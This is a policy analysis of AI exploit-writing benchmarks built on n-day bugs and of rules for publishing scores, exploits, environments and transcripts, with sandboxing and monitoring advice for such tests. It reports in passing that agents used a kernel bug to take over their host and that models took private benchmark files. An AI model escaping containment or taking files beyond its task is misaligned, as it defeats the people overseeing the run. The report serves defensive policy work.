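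Zero-days are also becoming harder to distinguish from known bugs. About a third of the flaws in OpenAI's run were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). A model might have learned of such a bug from the discussion, so finding it doesn't prove the model's ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* describes how researcher Jia Jie used AI to find a kernel bug for a hacking contest. The bug had gone unnoticed for two to three years, but an AI system called KyleBot reported it two days before the contest. If different AI systems keep finding the same bugs within days of one another, testers can't count on a zero-day staying secret until the fix is ready.

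### Keeping n-day materials private

Keeping n-day materials private gives attackers less to copy. It also keeps the answers out of future training data, so the test stays useful for longer. But nobody else can repeat a private test. Lee and Brumley fixed the version of every ExploitBench component they could, so that someone who rebuilds an environment years later gets the same result. Other researchers can do this only because the environments are public.

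Outsiders can still check private results if the tester shows them the evidence. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave all the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The public got Mythos Preview's scores without its transcripts. Lee and Brumley were working with Anthropic on these tests, so their check was not fully independent, but it was much better than asking readers to trust the company.

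Privacy does nothing to make the run itself safer, and a thief can still take private files, as OpenAI's models did with CyberGym's.

### Memorised answers and the age of the fix

As a fix gets older, more machines receive it, but people also have more time to publish exploits that may end up in a model's training data. To rule out completely that the model is recalling an exploit, a tester needs bugs that became public after the training data ends. If the data ends in December and the developer tests the model in May, every qualifying bug has been public for less than about five months. To use only bugs with year-old fixes, the developer would have to wait at least until the following December, by which time newer models would probably have replaced this one.

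*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) shows how hazardous recent bugs can be. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, to turn public Linux fixes into attacks that let an ordinary Android app take over the device. From 10,301 Linux vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2024 and September 2026, they selected 152 that looked relevant. The model triggered 38 of them from an app and built working exploits for 17, at an average cost of $1,692 per exploit, including failed attempts. They also had the model adapt nine of the exploits to Google's Pixel phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

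Pixel phones received a fix during the study in eight cases, each covering one bug on one phone model, and the median wait after the upstream fix was 181 days. The typical wait is probably longer, because the median leaves out phones that still had no fix. A bug recent enough that an AI model could not have learned it in training may therefore still be unpatched on most of these phones.

The table shows how five tests handled the conflict: Anthropic's Linux walkthroughs, Anthropic's Windows test, the Linux study by Pu and colleagues, the Android study, and the Firefox test by Ament and colleagues.

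| Test | When the bugs or fixes became public | When the results came out | Could the model have seen the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux walkthroughs | Autumn 2024 | April 2026 | Yes |
| Linux study | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 | For bugs from before October 2024 |
| Windows test | January and February 2026 | June 2026 | No |
| Android study | January 2024 to September 2026 | November 2026 | For some bugs |
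| Firefox test | Autumn 2026 | October 2026 | Very unlikely |

The Linux walkthroughs used only fixes that had been out for more than a year, so they are the most open to doubts about whether the model relied on memory. The Windows test is less open to these doubts because its fixes were four to five months old, and the Firefox test largely avoids them because its fixes hadn't yet reached users.

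Using only recent bugs can also leave too few to test. For their smart-contract test, Cheng and colleagues used only the 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest date in any model's training data. Mythos Preview succeeded on all of them, so this set can't show whether a later model is more likely to succeed.

The available evidence suggests that remembering bugs from training doesn't make a large difference to models' results, which weakens the case for testing them on recent bugs. In Pu and colleagues' study, the models' training data ended on 30 September 2024, but they still triggered more than half of the bugs reported after that date. In the Android study, the model built exploits for six of the 12 bugs with CVE numbers from 2024, one of the six from 2025 and ten of the 20 from 2026. If memory had been the main reason for its success, it should have done better on the older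 bugs.

One result in the Android study seems to conflict with this. Ten of the 38 bugs already had public exploits, and the model succeeded on seven of those (70%), compared with ten of the other 28 (36%). The researchers had turned off web search, so the model couldn't look the exploits up, but it might have remembered them from training. Memory is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because nine of the ten bugs have CVE numbers from 2026 and their exploits probably came out too late for the training data. A more likely explanation is that those ten bugs were all known to be exploitable, while some of the other 28 may not be.

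The samples are small, and Pu and colleagues measured only triggering. Still, the results suggest that a tester could use mostly older bugs and add a few recent ones as a check. If the model does about as well on both groups, memory probably isn't inflating the score.

Testers can also reuse bugs that they discovered themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Mozilla fixed them all in the next version, and Carlini and colleagues then used them as a benchmark. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181. If the finder of a bug never publishes an exploit, later models have less to memorise, and the finder can wait a year before using the bug in a test. This advantage lasts only until someone else writes an exploit from the patch and publishes it.

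### What defenders gain from n-day work

The best-supported benefit of n-day testing is that it shows more accurately which bugs are serious. Mythos Preview built a full Windows exploit for a bug that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. One of the Linux walkthroughs covers a bug that an automatic testing tool had classified as a faulty read, because the tool reported only the first error. The bug also let an attacker change memory, which is much more dangerous. In the Android study, only three of the 17 exploited bugs had appeared in Google's Android security bulletins, so phone makers who relied on the bulletins would have missed the other 14. Shehada and Qian suggest that maintainers could use the same automated method to learn quickly which Linux fixes matter for Android.

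It is harder to show that n-day tests have made anyone release fixes faster. Mozilla now updates Firefox roughly weekly, and CISA mentioned AI when it shortened its deadlines, but neither change can be traced to a particular published test. Defenders also don't need exploit code to get most of these benefits. Once a phone maker learns that an app can use a certain bug to take over a phone, it can act even if the exploit stays private.

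Exploits are most useful to people who design mitigations, because they need to test their designs against real attacks. Google has paid for such attacks for years.

### Google's kernelCTF and v8CTF

kernelCTF and v8CTF are standing contests in which people attack copies of the Linux kernel and V8 that Google runs for the purpose. An entrant proves that the exploit works by stealing a secret from Google's machine. Both contests accept n-days. Google (2023) describes its goal for kernelCTF as a pipeline for building and measuring mitigations that make the kernel harder to exploit.

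N-days are well suited to testing new defences, as one kernelCTF target shows. Google runs a kernel with experimental mitigations and deliberately updates it less often than its other targets, so that more known bugs still work on it. To win the reward, an exploit has to clearly bypass the mitigations and succeed at least 70% of the time. Google also rewards new techniques demonstrated on a bug that someone has already exploited.

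The main kernelCTF target paid $21,337 for an exploit, plus $10,000 if it worked in 90% of runs and $20,000 if it used a zero-day. These amounts come from rules dating from around the start of 2024, so they may have changed. Those rules don't mention AI. v8CTF pays $10,000. According to SecurityWeek, Google counts an exploit as a zero-day entry only if the entrant also reported the bug, and treats all others as n-days. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley still described v8CTF as paying $10,000 for n-days.

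kernelCTF entrants must publish their exploits to get paid. Google recommends waiting until 30 days after the vulnerability's disclosure, to give the industry time to install the fix. That is much shorter than the median of 181 days for Google's own Pixel phones, although the two periods don't start on quite the same day. Many kernelCTF exploits wouldn't work from an Android app without changes, if at all, because Android blocks apps from much of the kernel. But the model in the Android study built working exploits for seven of the ten bugs that already had public ones.

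NebuSec, a security research group, says its AI agent has won kernelCTF several times and earned more than $200,000 in bug rewards. SecurityWeek reports that Google cut its rewards for Chrome bugs in 2026 and is phasing out bonuses for some kinds of exploit after a surge in AI-driven submissions. It is unclear whether Google has changed the rules of kernelCTF or v8CTF for the same reason.

### How much safer than zero-days

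A zero-day exploit works on every machine that runs the affected software in a suitable configuration. Going by Qualys's patching data, an exploit for a month-old bug threatens roughly a third as many machines, and one for a year-old bug roughly a tenth. For Pixel phones, n-days may be only slightly safer than zero-days for the first six months.

Testers also usually keep a zero-day exploit secret until there is a fix, but they may publish an n-day exploit as soon as they finish the study. The published n-day exploit can therefore do more harm, even if it works on only a third of machines and the secret zero-day exploit works on all of them.

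The kernel bug that OpenAI's agents used to take over their host in July was an n-day, CVE-2026-53362. SecurityWeek reports that CISA has since added it to the KEV catalog. It is also one of the 17 bugs for which Shehada and Qian's model built an Android exploit, and that exploit worked on a Pixel 10. An exploit for an unknown kernel bug would have been worse, because owners would have had no patch to install, but this one was still dangerous to anyone who hadn't installed the patch.

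## Which rules for handling and publishing fit the evidence?

The evidence fits a rule that requires publishers to wait a minimum time after users can install the fix, then answer a few questions about how much harm the particular release could do. None of the rules described below works this way for n-day exploits. Most published policies instead cover how long a software maker gets to fix a newly reported bug.

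### The rules in use

Three rules come from n-day studies described earlier. Three others are standing policies: Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*; the policy that Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* for Google Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days; and the rules on exploit code at GitHub, a code-sharing website.

| Rule | What it covers | What has to happen before publication |
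|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, April 2026 | Walkthroughs of Linux bugs | The fix has been out for over a year |
| Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Choice of Firefox bugs | The fix has been in the public source code for 90 days |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | Bugs in ExploitGym | An upstream fix exists |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | New bugs and techniques that the tests reveal | A patch exists, or 90 days have passed |
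| Anthropic, for bugs reported before 2027 | Bugs that Anthropic finds | 90 days or a patch; full details 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, for bugs reported from 1 January 2027 | Bugs that Anthropic finds | 30 days (serious bugs), 45 days (others) or a patch; full details 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero | Bugs that Project Zero finds | 90 days from the report, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
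| GitHub | Exploit code that users upload | Nothing, but GitHub may restrict code during a very widespread attack |

The n-day researchers each chose a condition for one study, whereas Anthropic has a standing policy. That policy applies only to bugs that Anthropic discovers, so it doesn't cover when the company may publish an exploit for a fixed bug that someone else found. Xiao and colleagues published scores, times and costs for the Windows bugs, whose patches were four to five months old. They withheld the exploit code, although the policy didn't require them to.

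Read literally, ExploitGym's promise to withhold new findings still lets the researchers release an exploit as soon as a patch is available, when almost nobody has installed it. The promise also refers to a "standard" 90-day period that is going out of use.

Under Anthropic's old policy, the makers of a seriously flawed program could have up to 135 days before the company published full details, if they released a patch on day 90. From January, the equivalent is 60 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for the shorter deadlines: models can help write fixes, and when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company will still negotiate deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

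Anthropic can also lengthen the wait after a patch if installing it is unusually complex or the bug affects unusually many systems. Of all these rules, this comes closest to making publication depend on how many systems remain exposed, but the policy sets no threshold for that number. It also doesn't clearly separate the details that Anthropic may publish as soon as a patch exists from the "full technical details" that have to wait another month. Garrity criticised the same ambiguity in the old version of the policy in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

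Project Zero, by contrast, has abolished its 30-day wait between a patch and publication. Since 2021 it had given makers 90 days to fix a bug and users another 30 to install the fix. It dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026, three days before Anthropic announced its changes. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so the delay protects nobody and creates "a false sense of secrecy".

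Both positions make sense if they concern different material. Project Zero's argument works well for descriptions of a bug. In the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, a short description helped little beyond the patch itself, so holding one back protects few people. But GPT-5.6 still failed to exploit most of the programs, so holding back a working exploit may still protect many.

### What hosts and access programmes control

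GitHub wrote its current policy after a dispute in 2021. In early March, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released patches for flaws in its Exchange email server that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already using. A week later, a researcher reverse-engineered the patches and uploaded a proof-of-concept exploit to GitHub. According to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021), Microsoft's security team took the code down six hours later. By then, others had copied it to other sites. After researchers protested, GitHub let them upload it again.

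GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permits exploit code for research. The current policy still does, but it lets GitHub step in when attackers use the site itself to deliver an exploit on a very large scale. GitHub then usually puts the code behind a login, and removes it only as a last resort. The restriction is temporary where possible, and the owner can appeal.

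This rule does little to stop an attacker who downloads the code once and uses it from somewhere else. A host also acts only after publication, and the Exchange case suggests that acting six hours later can be too late. So only the tester can reliably keep an exploit private, and the tester has to decide before uploading it.

AI developers control access to their models. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let approved security researchers use models with fewer safeguards. Wang and colleagues, who worked under both programmes, note that they remove only the filters around a model, not the tendency to refuse that it learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of their tasks. Verified access limits who can make an exploit with a restricted model, but it doesn't settle what approved researchers may publish.

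### What a publication rule should depend on

The harm from a release depends on how many more break-ins it causes. For one bug, the number of extra machines that attackers take over is roughly

machines in use × share without the fix × increase in the chance of attack.

Suppose 100 million people use a browser and 0.1% of them lack a certain fix. Publishing an exploit raises each unpatched user's chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, because attackers still have to lure people to a malicious page. The release then causes

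100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 100 extra break-ins.

Now suppose 50,000 companies use a network device and 40% of them lack the fix. Attackers can scan the internet for these devices and attack them automatically, so publication raises the chance of attack by five percentage points:

50,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1,000 extra break-ins.

The figures are invented, and testers will seldom know the last one, but the example shows why no single number is enough. The browser has five times as many exposed machines as the network device, yet the release does a tenth as much harm.

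Six factors cover most of what a tester needs to estimate. Four of them resemble the questions in CISA's patching directive, because an owner deciding what to patch first and a tester deciding what to publish both care about how dangerous a bug is. The other two, which CISA doesn't ask about, concern what the release would add.

To estimate how many systems are still exposed, the tester can ask the maker how many people run each version, or use counts from companies that scan the internet. The release of a patch doesn't show how many people have installed it. Anthropic (2026) notes on its dashboard of bugs it has reported that its count of patched bugs "does not guarantee that those patches have been widely installed". If the tester can't get a number, it is safer to assume that a substantial minority of machines never got the fix.

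**Known exploitation** can reduce or increase the harm of releasing exploit code. Groups that already have an exploit gain nothing from another one. But their attacks show that the bug is useful and that vulnerable targets remain, which gives other groups a reason to want an exploit. After SAP patched a NetWeaver flaw in 2025, Google tracked six more groups that began using it. Known attacks should therefore count against releasing code unless an equivalent exploit is already public.

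An exploit that works over the internet without any action by the victim can reach every exposed machine in hours, while one that requires existing access to a machine helps only attackers who already have that access.

ExploitBench's tiers provide an existing scale for how much control an exploit gives, from a crash to full control of the program. But the same tier can give an attacker different amounts of control on different targets. Cheng and colleagues compare running code in V8 to taking over a browser tab, whereas a Windows kernel exploit can take over the whole computer.

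If an equivalent exploit is already public, publishing a second adds little risk. To count as equivalent, the public exploit should work on the same versions, give an attacker the same control and be about as reliable. The public exploits for CVE-2023-6702 would not count, because they worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time.

**A new technique** that works with other bugs can do harm even when nobody is exposed to the original one. The calculation above leaves this harm out, so the tester has to assess it separately.

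### Why the age of a fix isn't enough

The age of a fix is a useful rough guide to how risky it is to publish an exploit. As time passes, more owners install the fix, and attackers get access to better models, so a published exploit saves them less work. But age can be misleading even about how many owners have installed the fix or how much work the exploit saves attackers.

One problem is deciding when to start counting. Xiao and colleagues counted their 90 days from when a fix appeared in Mozilla's source code, not from its release to users. Three of the 18 fixes were released in Firefox 149 on 24 March 2026, only 76 days before the study appeared on 8 June. A Linux fix that has to pass through a phone maker can reach users six months or more after it appears in the source code.

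Age also reveals little about how many machines will never get the fix, or whether the later stages of an exploit still work.

Even so, there is a serious case for a simple time limit. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Arguing with makers about each one, including whether it counts as fixed, is becoming unmanageable. A fixed deadline avoids these arguments, lets both sides automate the process, and tells everyone in advance what will happen and when.

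Anthropic's experience shows how exceptions weaken a deadline. About three weeks after the company launched its public list of reported bugs, Garrity found ten that had passed the 90-day limit without being disclosed, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic was still holding overdue reports on serious bugs and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Each delay may have been justified, but outsiders can't easily verify that.

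Testers gain attention by publishing n-day exploits, so if a rule relies on their judgement, they are likely to find too many reasons to publish.

But two of Project Zero's arguments don't apply to n-days. The first is that a deadline pressures the maker to fix the bug. With an n-day, the maker has already fixed it, and the people at risk are owners who haven't installed the fix, most of whom will never hear of the tester's deadline. The second is Silvanovich's argument that severity shouldn't be a basis for disclosure because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to discover a bug. Once a patch is public, attackers already know about the bug, and what matters is how much damage they can do with it.

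A compromise is to set a minimum wait that the other factors can only lengthen. For exploit code, a reasonable minimum is 90 days from the day users of the affected product can install the fix. In Qualys's data, patching slows sharply after about three months, so most of the benefit of waiting comes before then. By this measure, kernelCTF's recommended 30 days is short. The 90-day figure is a judgement, and it should come down if patching speeds up.

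Testers can set their thresholds for the other questions before the test begins, which makes those questions harder to evade. They can then publish their answers with the results and have someone outside the team check them.

### What to publish under which conditions

The table applies the six factors to the five kinds of material a test produces. It is an inference from the evidence in earlier sections, and no organisation has adopted it as a standard. It assumes the minimum wait for exploit code is over.

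| Condition | Scores | Write-ups | Exploit code | Environments | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many systems lack the fix | Tell the maker before naming the bug | Describe only the effect and the remedy | Withhold | Leave the bug out | Withhold |
| Attackers already use the bug | Name the bug | Add ways to detect attacks | Withhold | Leave the bug out | Withhold |
| Attackers can automate a remote attack | Name the bug and the remedy | Leave out how to reach the target | Withhold | Leave the bug out | Withhold |
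| The exploit gives full control | Publish | Leave out the later stages | Release at most a crash | Grade only crashes | Withhold |
| An equivalent exploit is public | Publish | Publish | Publish if it is no more reliable or powerful | Publish | Remove anything the public exploit lacks |
| The technique is new and still works | Publish | Leave out the technique | Withhold the stages that use it | Publish if the files don't reveal it | Withhold |

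Known attacks, remote exploitation and full control of the target system matter only while many systems lack the fix. If almost every system has it, the risk is small even after multiplying by these factors, and the tester can publish. If an equivalent exploit is already public, most of the restrictions no longer apply, even if many systems are still exposed. But a new technique is a reason to hold material back even if no system still has the original bug.

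A model's total score is the safest result to publish. Whether it can exploit a specific, named bug is more sensitive, because defenders can use that result to decide what to patch first, but attackers can use it to decide which exploit is worth paying to have a model write. If the bug is already in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, attackers already know it is worth exploiting, so publishing the result mainly helps defenders.

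Environments and transcripts need one more check, because they can help train a model long after the bug has stopped mattering. A tester can ask whether an ordinary customer could have produced the same transcripts. If so, as with ExploitBench's eight public models, releasing them adds little to what people can already get. If the developer had switched off the model's safeguards or the model isn't public, the transcripts should go only to researchers whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The most sensitive part of an environment is a grader that rewards the later stages of an attack on a kernel or browser. A tester could publish the vulnerable program with a grader for crashes and share the rest on request.

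### Three examples

#### A browser bug fixed two years ago

If the bug is in V8, nearly all Chrome users will have the fix because Chrome updates itself. Users of other programs that contain V8, such as Slack, Discord and Node.js, which runs on many servers, may not have it. The tester should check when the most widely used of these programs adopted the fix.

If they all did so long ago, the tester can publish the scores, a full write-up, the code and the environment. The exception is a new technique. If the later stages of the exploit still work on the current version of V8, the tester should withhold them and tell Google, however old the bug is. Testers should check for this with results like the near-perfect exploit for CVE-2023-6702.

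#### A Windows kernel bug fixed four months ago

The bug lets an ordinary user take full control of the computer, attackers aren't known to use it, and no exploit is public. If a 90-day limit were the only rule, the tester could publish everything.

The other factors favor waiting. In Qualys's data, between 13% and 21% of instances were still unfixed at about this age, and those were bugs CISA had told people to fix urgently. Windows runs on so many machines that even a much smaller share would leave many of them vulnerable. The attack isn't remote, which reduces the danger, but criminal groups that already control infected computers could use it at once. In June, most attackers couldn't have built such an exploit themselves.

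The tester should therefore publish the total score and the cost, and keep the code and transcripts private. If the model has exploited a bug that Microsoft rated unlikely to be exploited, the tester should tell Microsoft before naming the bug publicly. Xiao and colleagues handled their Windows results similarly.

A decision to keep exploit code private needs a review date. The tester could review it every six months, because open-weight models catch up within months. Once anyone can download a model that builds the same exploit from the patch, withholding the code protects few people.

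#### An internet-facing device with no supported replacement

In this case, the flaw is in the KEV catalog, attackers can exploit it over the internet, and the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device and offers no supported replacement. A fix may exist for newer versions of the software, but the owners of this device can't install it, so for them the bug is effectively unfixed.

This danger declines very little with time, because the number of exposed devices falls only when owners disconnect them or they break. A rule based on age would eventually allow an exploit to be published even if most of the devices were still in use.

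The tester should name the bug and say plainly that owners need to disconnect the device or put it behind something that blocks the attack. Listing signs that an attacker has already broken in would also help. The exploit code, environment and transcripts should stay private indefinitely, unless an equivalent exploit is already public. The tester loses little, because plenty of other bugs can be used to measure a model.

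Keeping an exploit secret can still limit harm when some attackers already have one, though not if they all do. The groups known to use a flaw are often only the first, and a free exploit for a device that nobody can patch would stay useful to attackers for years.

### Running the tests and storing the results

The age of a bug has little to do with whether a run stays contained, so these rules should apply to every test in which a model writes exploits. Most of them respond to a failure at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI in 2026:

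- Run the model's code in a virtual machine, on a host with the fixes for every publicly known kernel bug.
- Install the tools that the model needs beforehand and disconnect the internet. If it has to use a package server, treat that server as a target and watch it as closely as the test itself.
- Before the model starts, try to reach the outside world from inside the test to confirm that the connection is closed.
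- Use monitors that can block an action as it happens. Give one named person the job of stopping the run, and require a written reason for continuing after an alert.
- Give the model an approved way to report that it can't solve a task. This may make it less likely to break rules, although nobody has shown that it works.
- Store exploits and transcripts where no model under test can reach them, encrypt them, and record who opens them. Apply the same rules to contractors.
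- Wipe shared servers as well as the test machine between runs.

Hashes can make private results easier to check later. In Anthropic's public ledger of reported bugs, each entry starts as a hash and a date. Once the maintainer has the report, the entry also shows its status and the bug's severity. The project's name and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure period ends. Someone who withholds an n-day exploit could similarly publish the score and a hash of the code now, then release the code if the answers to the six questions change. Meanwhile, an outside expert could confirm that the exploit works.

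### When a test finds something unexpected

Testers can keep a promise to withhold new findings only if they notice them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days on its own while OpenAI was evaluating it.

Testers should therefore label every successful run to show whether the model used the assigned bug. If it used a different flaw, they should keep the transcript and the exploit private until someone has checked the current version of the software for that flaw, even if the assigned bug is ten years old.

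This work is slow, but there are few enough cases to manage. In the year to 2 November 2026, six outside security firms reviewed 6,376 possible vulnerabilities for Anthropic and confirmed 94% of them. ExploitGym's 206 break-ins through other flaws equal about 3% of the number reviewed.

The deadlines in Anthropic's new policy don't apply to bugs found by AI that no person has checked. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company did not say which deadline does apply to them. A zero-day exploit could therefore sit in a transcript indefinitely without any obligation to report it. Testers should set their own limit, measured in days, for reviewing test runs with unchecked findings.

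Testers should report a confirmed flaw at once, with a suggested fix if possible, because other people may find the same flaw. Garrity noticed several entries in Anthropic's ledger for which a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the bug, possibly because someone else had found it first. After reporting the flaw, testers should follow a normal disclosure deadline. Once the patch is out, they should withhold the exploit for at least as long as any other n-day exploit, although ExploitGym's wording would allow them to publish it the same day.

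Maintainers may not fix a reported bug quickly. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities by early November, and to its knowledge maintainers had fixed 629, or 12%. As disclosure deadlines shrink to 30 days, more bugs are likely to become public before a fix exists. Testers who choose bugs from public lists will need to check that each one has a fix, because a public bug without a fix is not an n-day.

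### Would these rules hurt defenders?

Supporters of open publication argue that defenders need real exploits to check whether their own systems are vulnerable and whether their security software notices an attack. During the Exchange dispute, Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* objected that removing the code stopped defenders from analysing it while attackers were breaking into servers around the world. Another researcher pointed out that attackers also use Metasploit, a collection of exploits that security teams rely on for testing.

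The objection is strongest when attackers already have the exploit and defenders don't. The rules above allow publication if an equivalent exploit is public, but an exploit that only criminals share wouldn't qualify. In that case the tester should give the code to the maker of the affected product and to verified defenders, as Anyday Security does with its exploits, and publish ways to detect the attack.

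Verified access favours large organisations. According to Quartz (2026), Project Glasswing gave about 50 large companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to Mythos. Independent researchers and small hospitals are less likely to get such access, though they may need help more. Anthropic later let participants share what they learned with outsiders, although The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that they still have to follow normal disclosure practice. Sharing through national response teams or open-source foundations could widen access further, but each additional recipient could leak the code.

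Openness also lets other scientists check results. The rules mostly preserve this for older bugs, because the environments and code can be public. For recent bugs, other scientists would have to rely on hashes and outside reviewers for a while. This loss is the main reason to set review dates instead of keeping everything secret by default.

### Should testers publish even less?

People who favour stricter secrecy can point out that a tester who delays can still publish later, but publication can't be undone, as the copies of the Exchange exploit showed. They can also argue that testers will underestimate the danger, because the number of exposed systems is hard to measure and a new technique is hard to recognise.

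This is a good argument for withholding finished exploits when in doubt, and the minimum wait and the one-way questions reflect it. It is a weaker argument for withholding scores and short descriptions, which reveal little beyond the patch itself but can alert a software maker that it has underestimated a bug. If the Windows results had stayed secret, Microsoft's customers would have had less reason to doubt its forecasts.

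The strict view is most persuasive for graders and environments, because they stay useful for training as owners install fixes. One objection is that ExploitBench and most of ExploitGym are already public, so withholding similar material now would achieve little, but this will soon stop applying. *Policy Pulse* reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, so researchers will need harder tests to measure the next models, probably with better graders for the later stages of an attack. Nobody has published those yet, so their builders can still choose to share them only with people they have checked.
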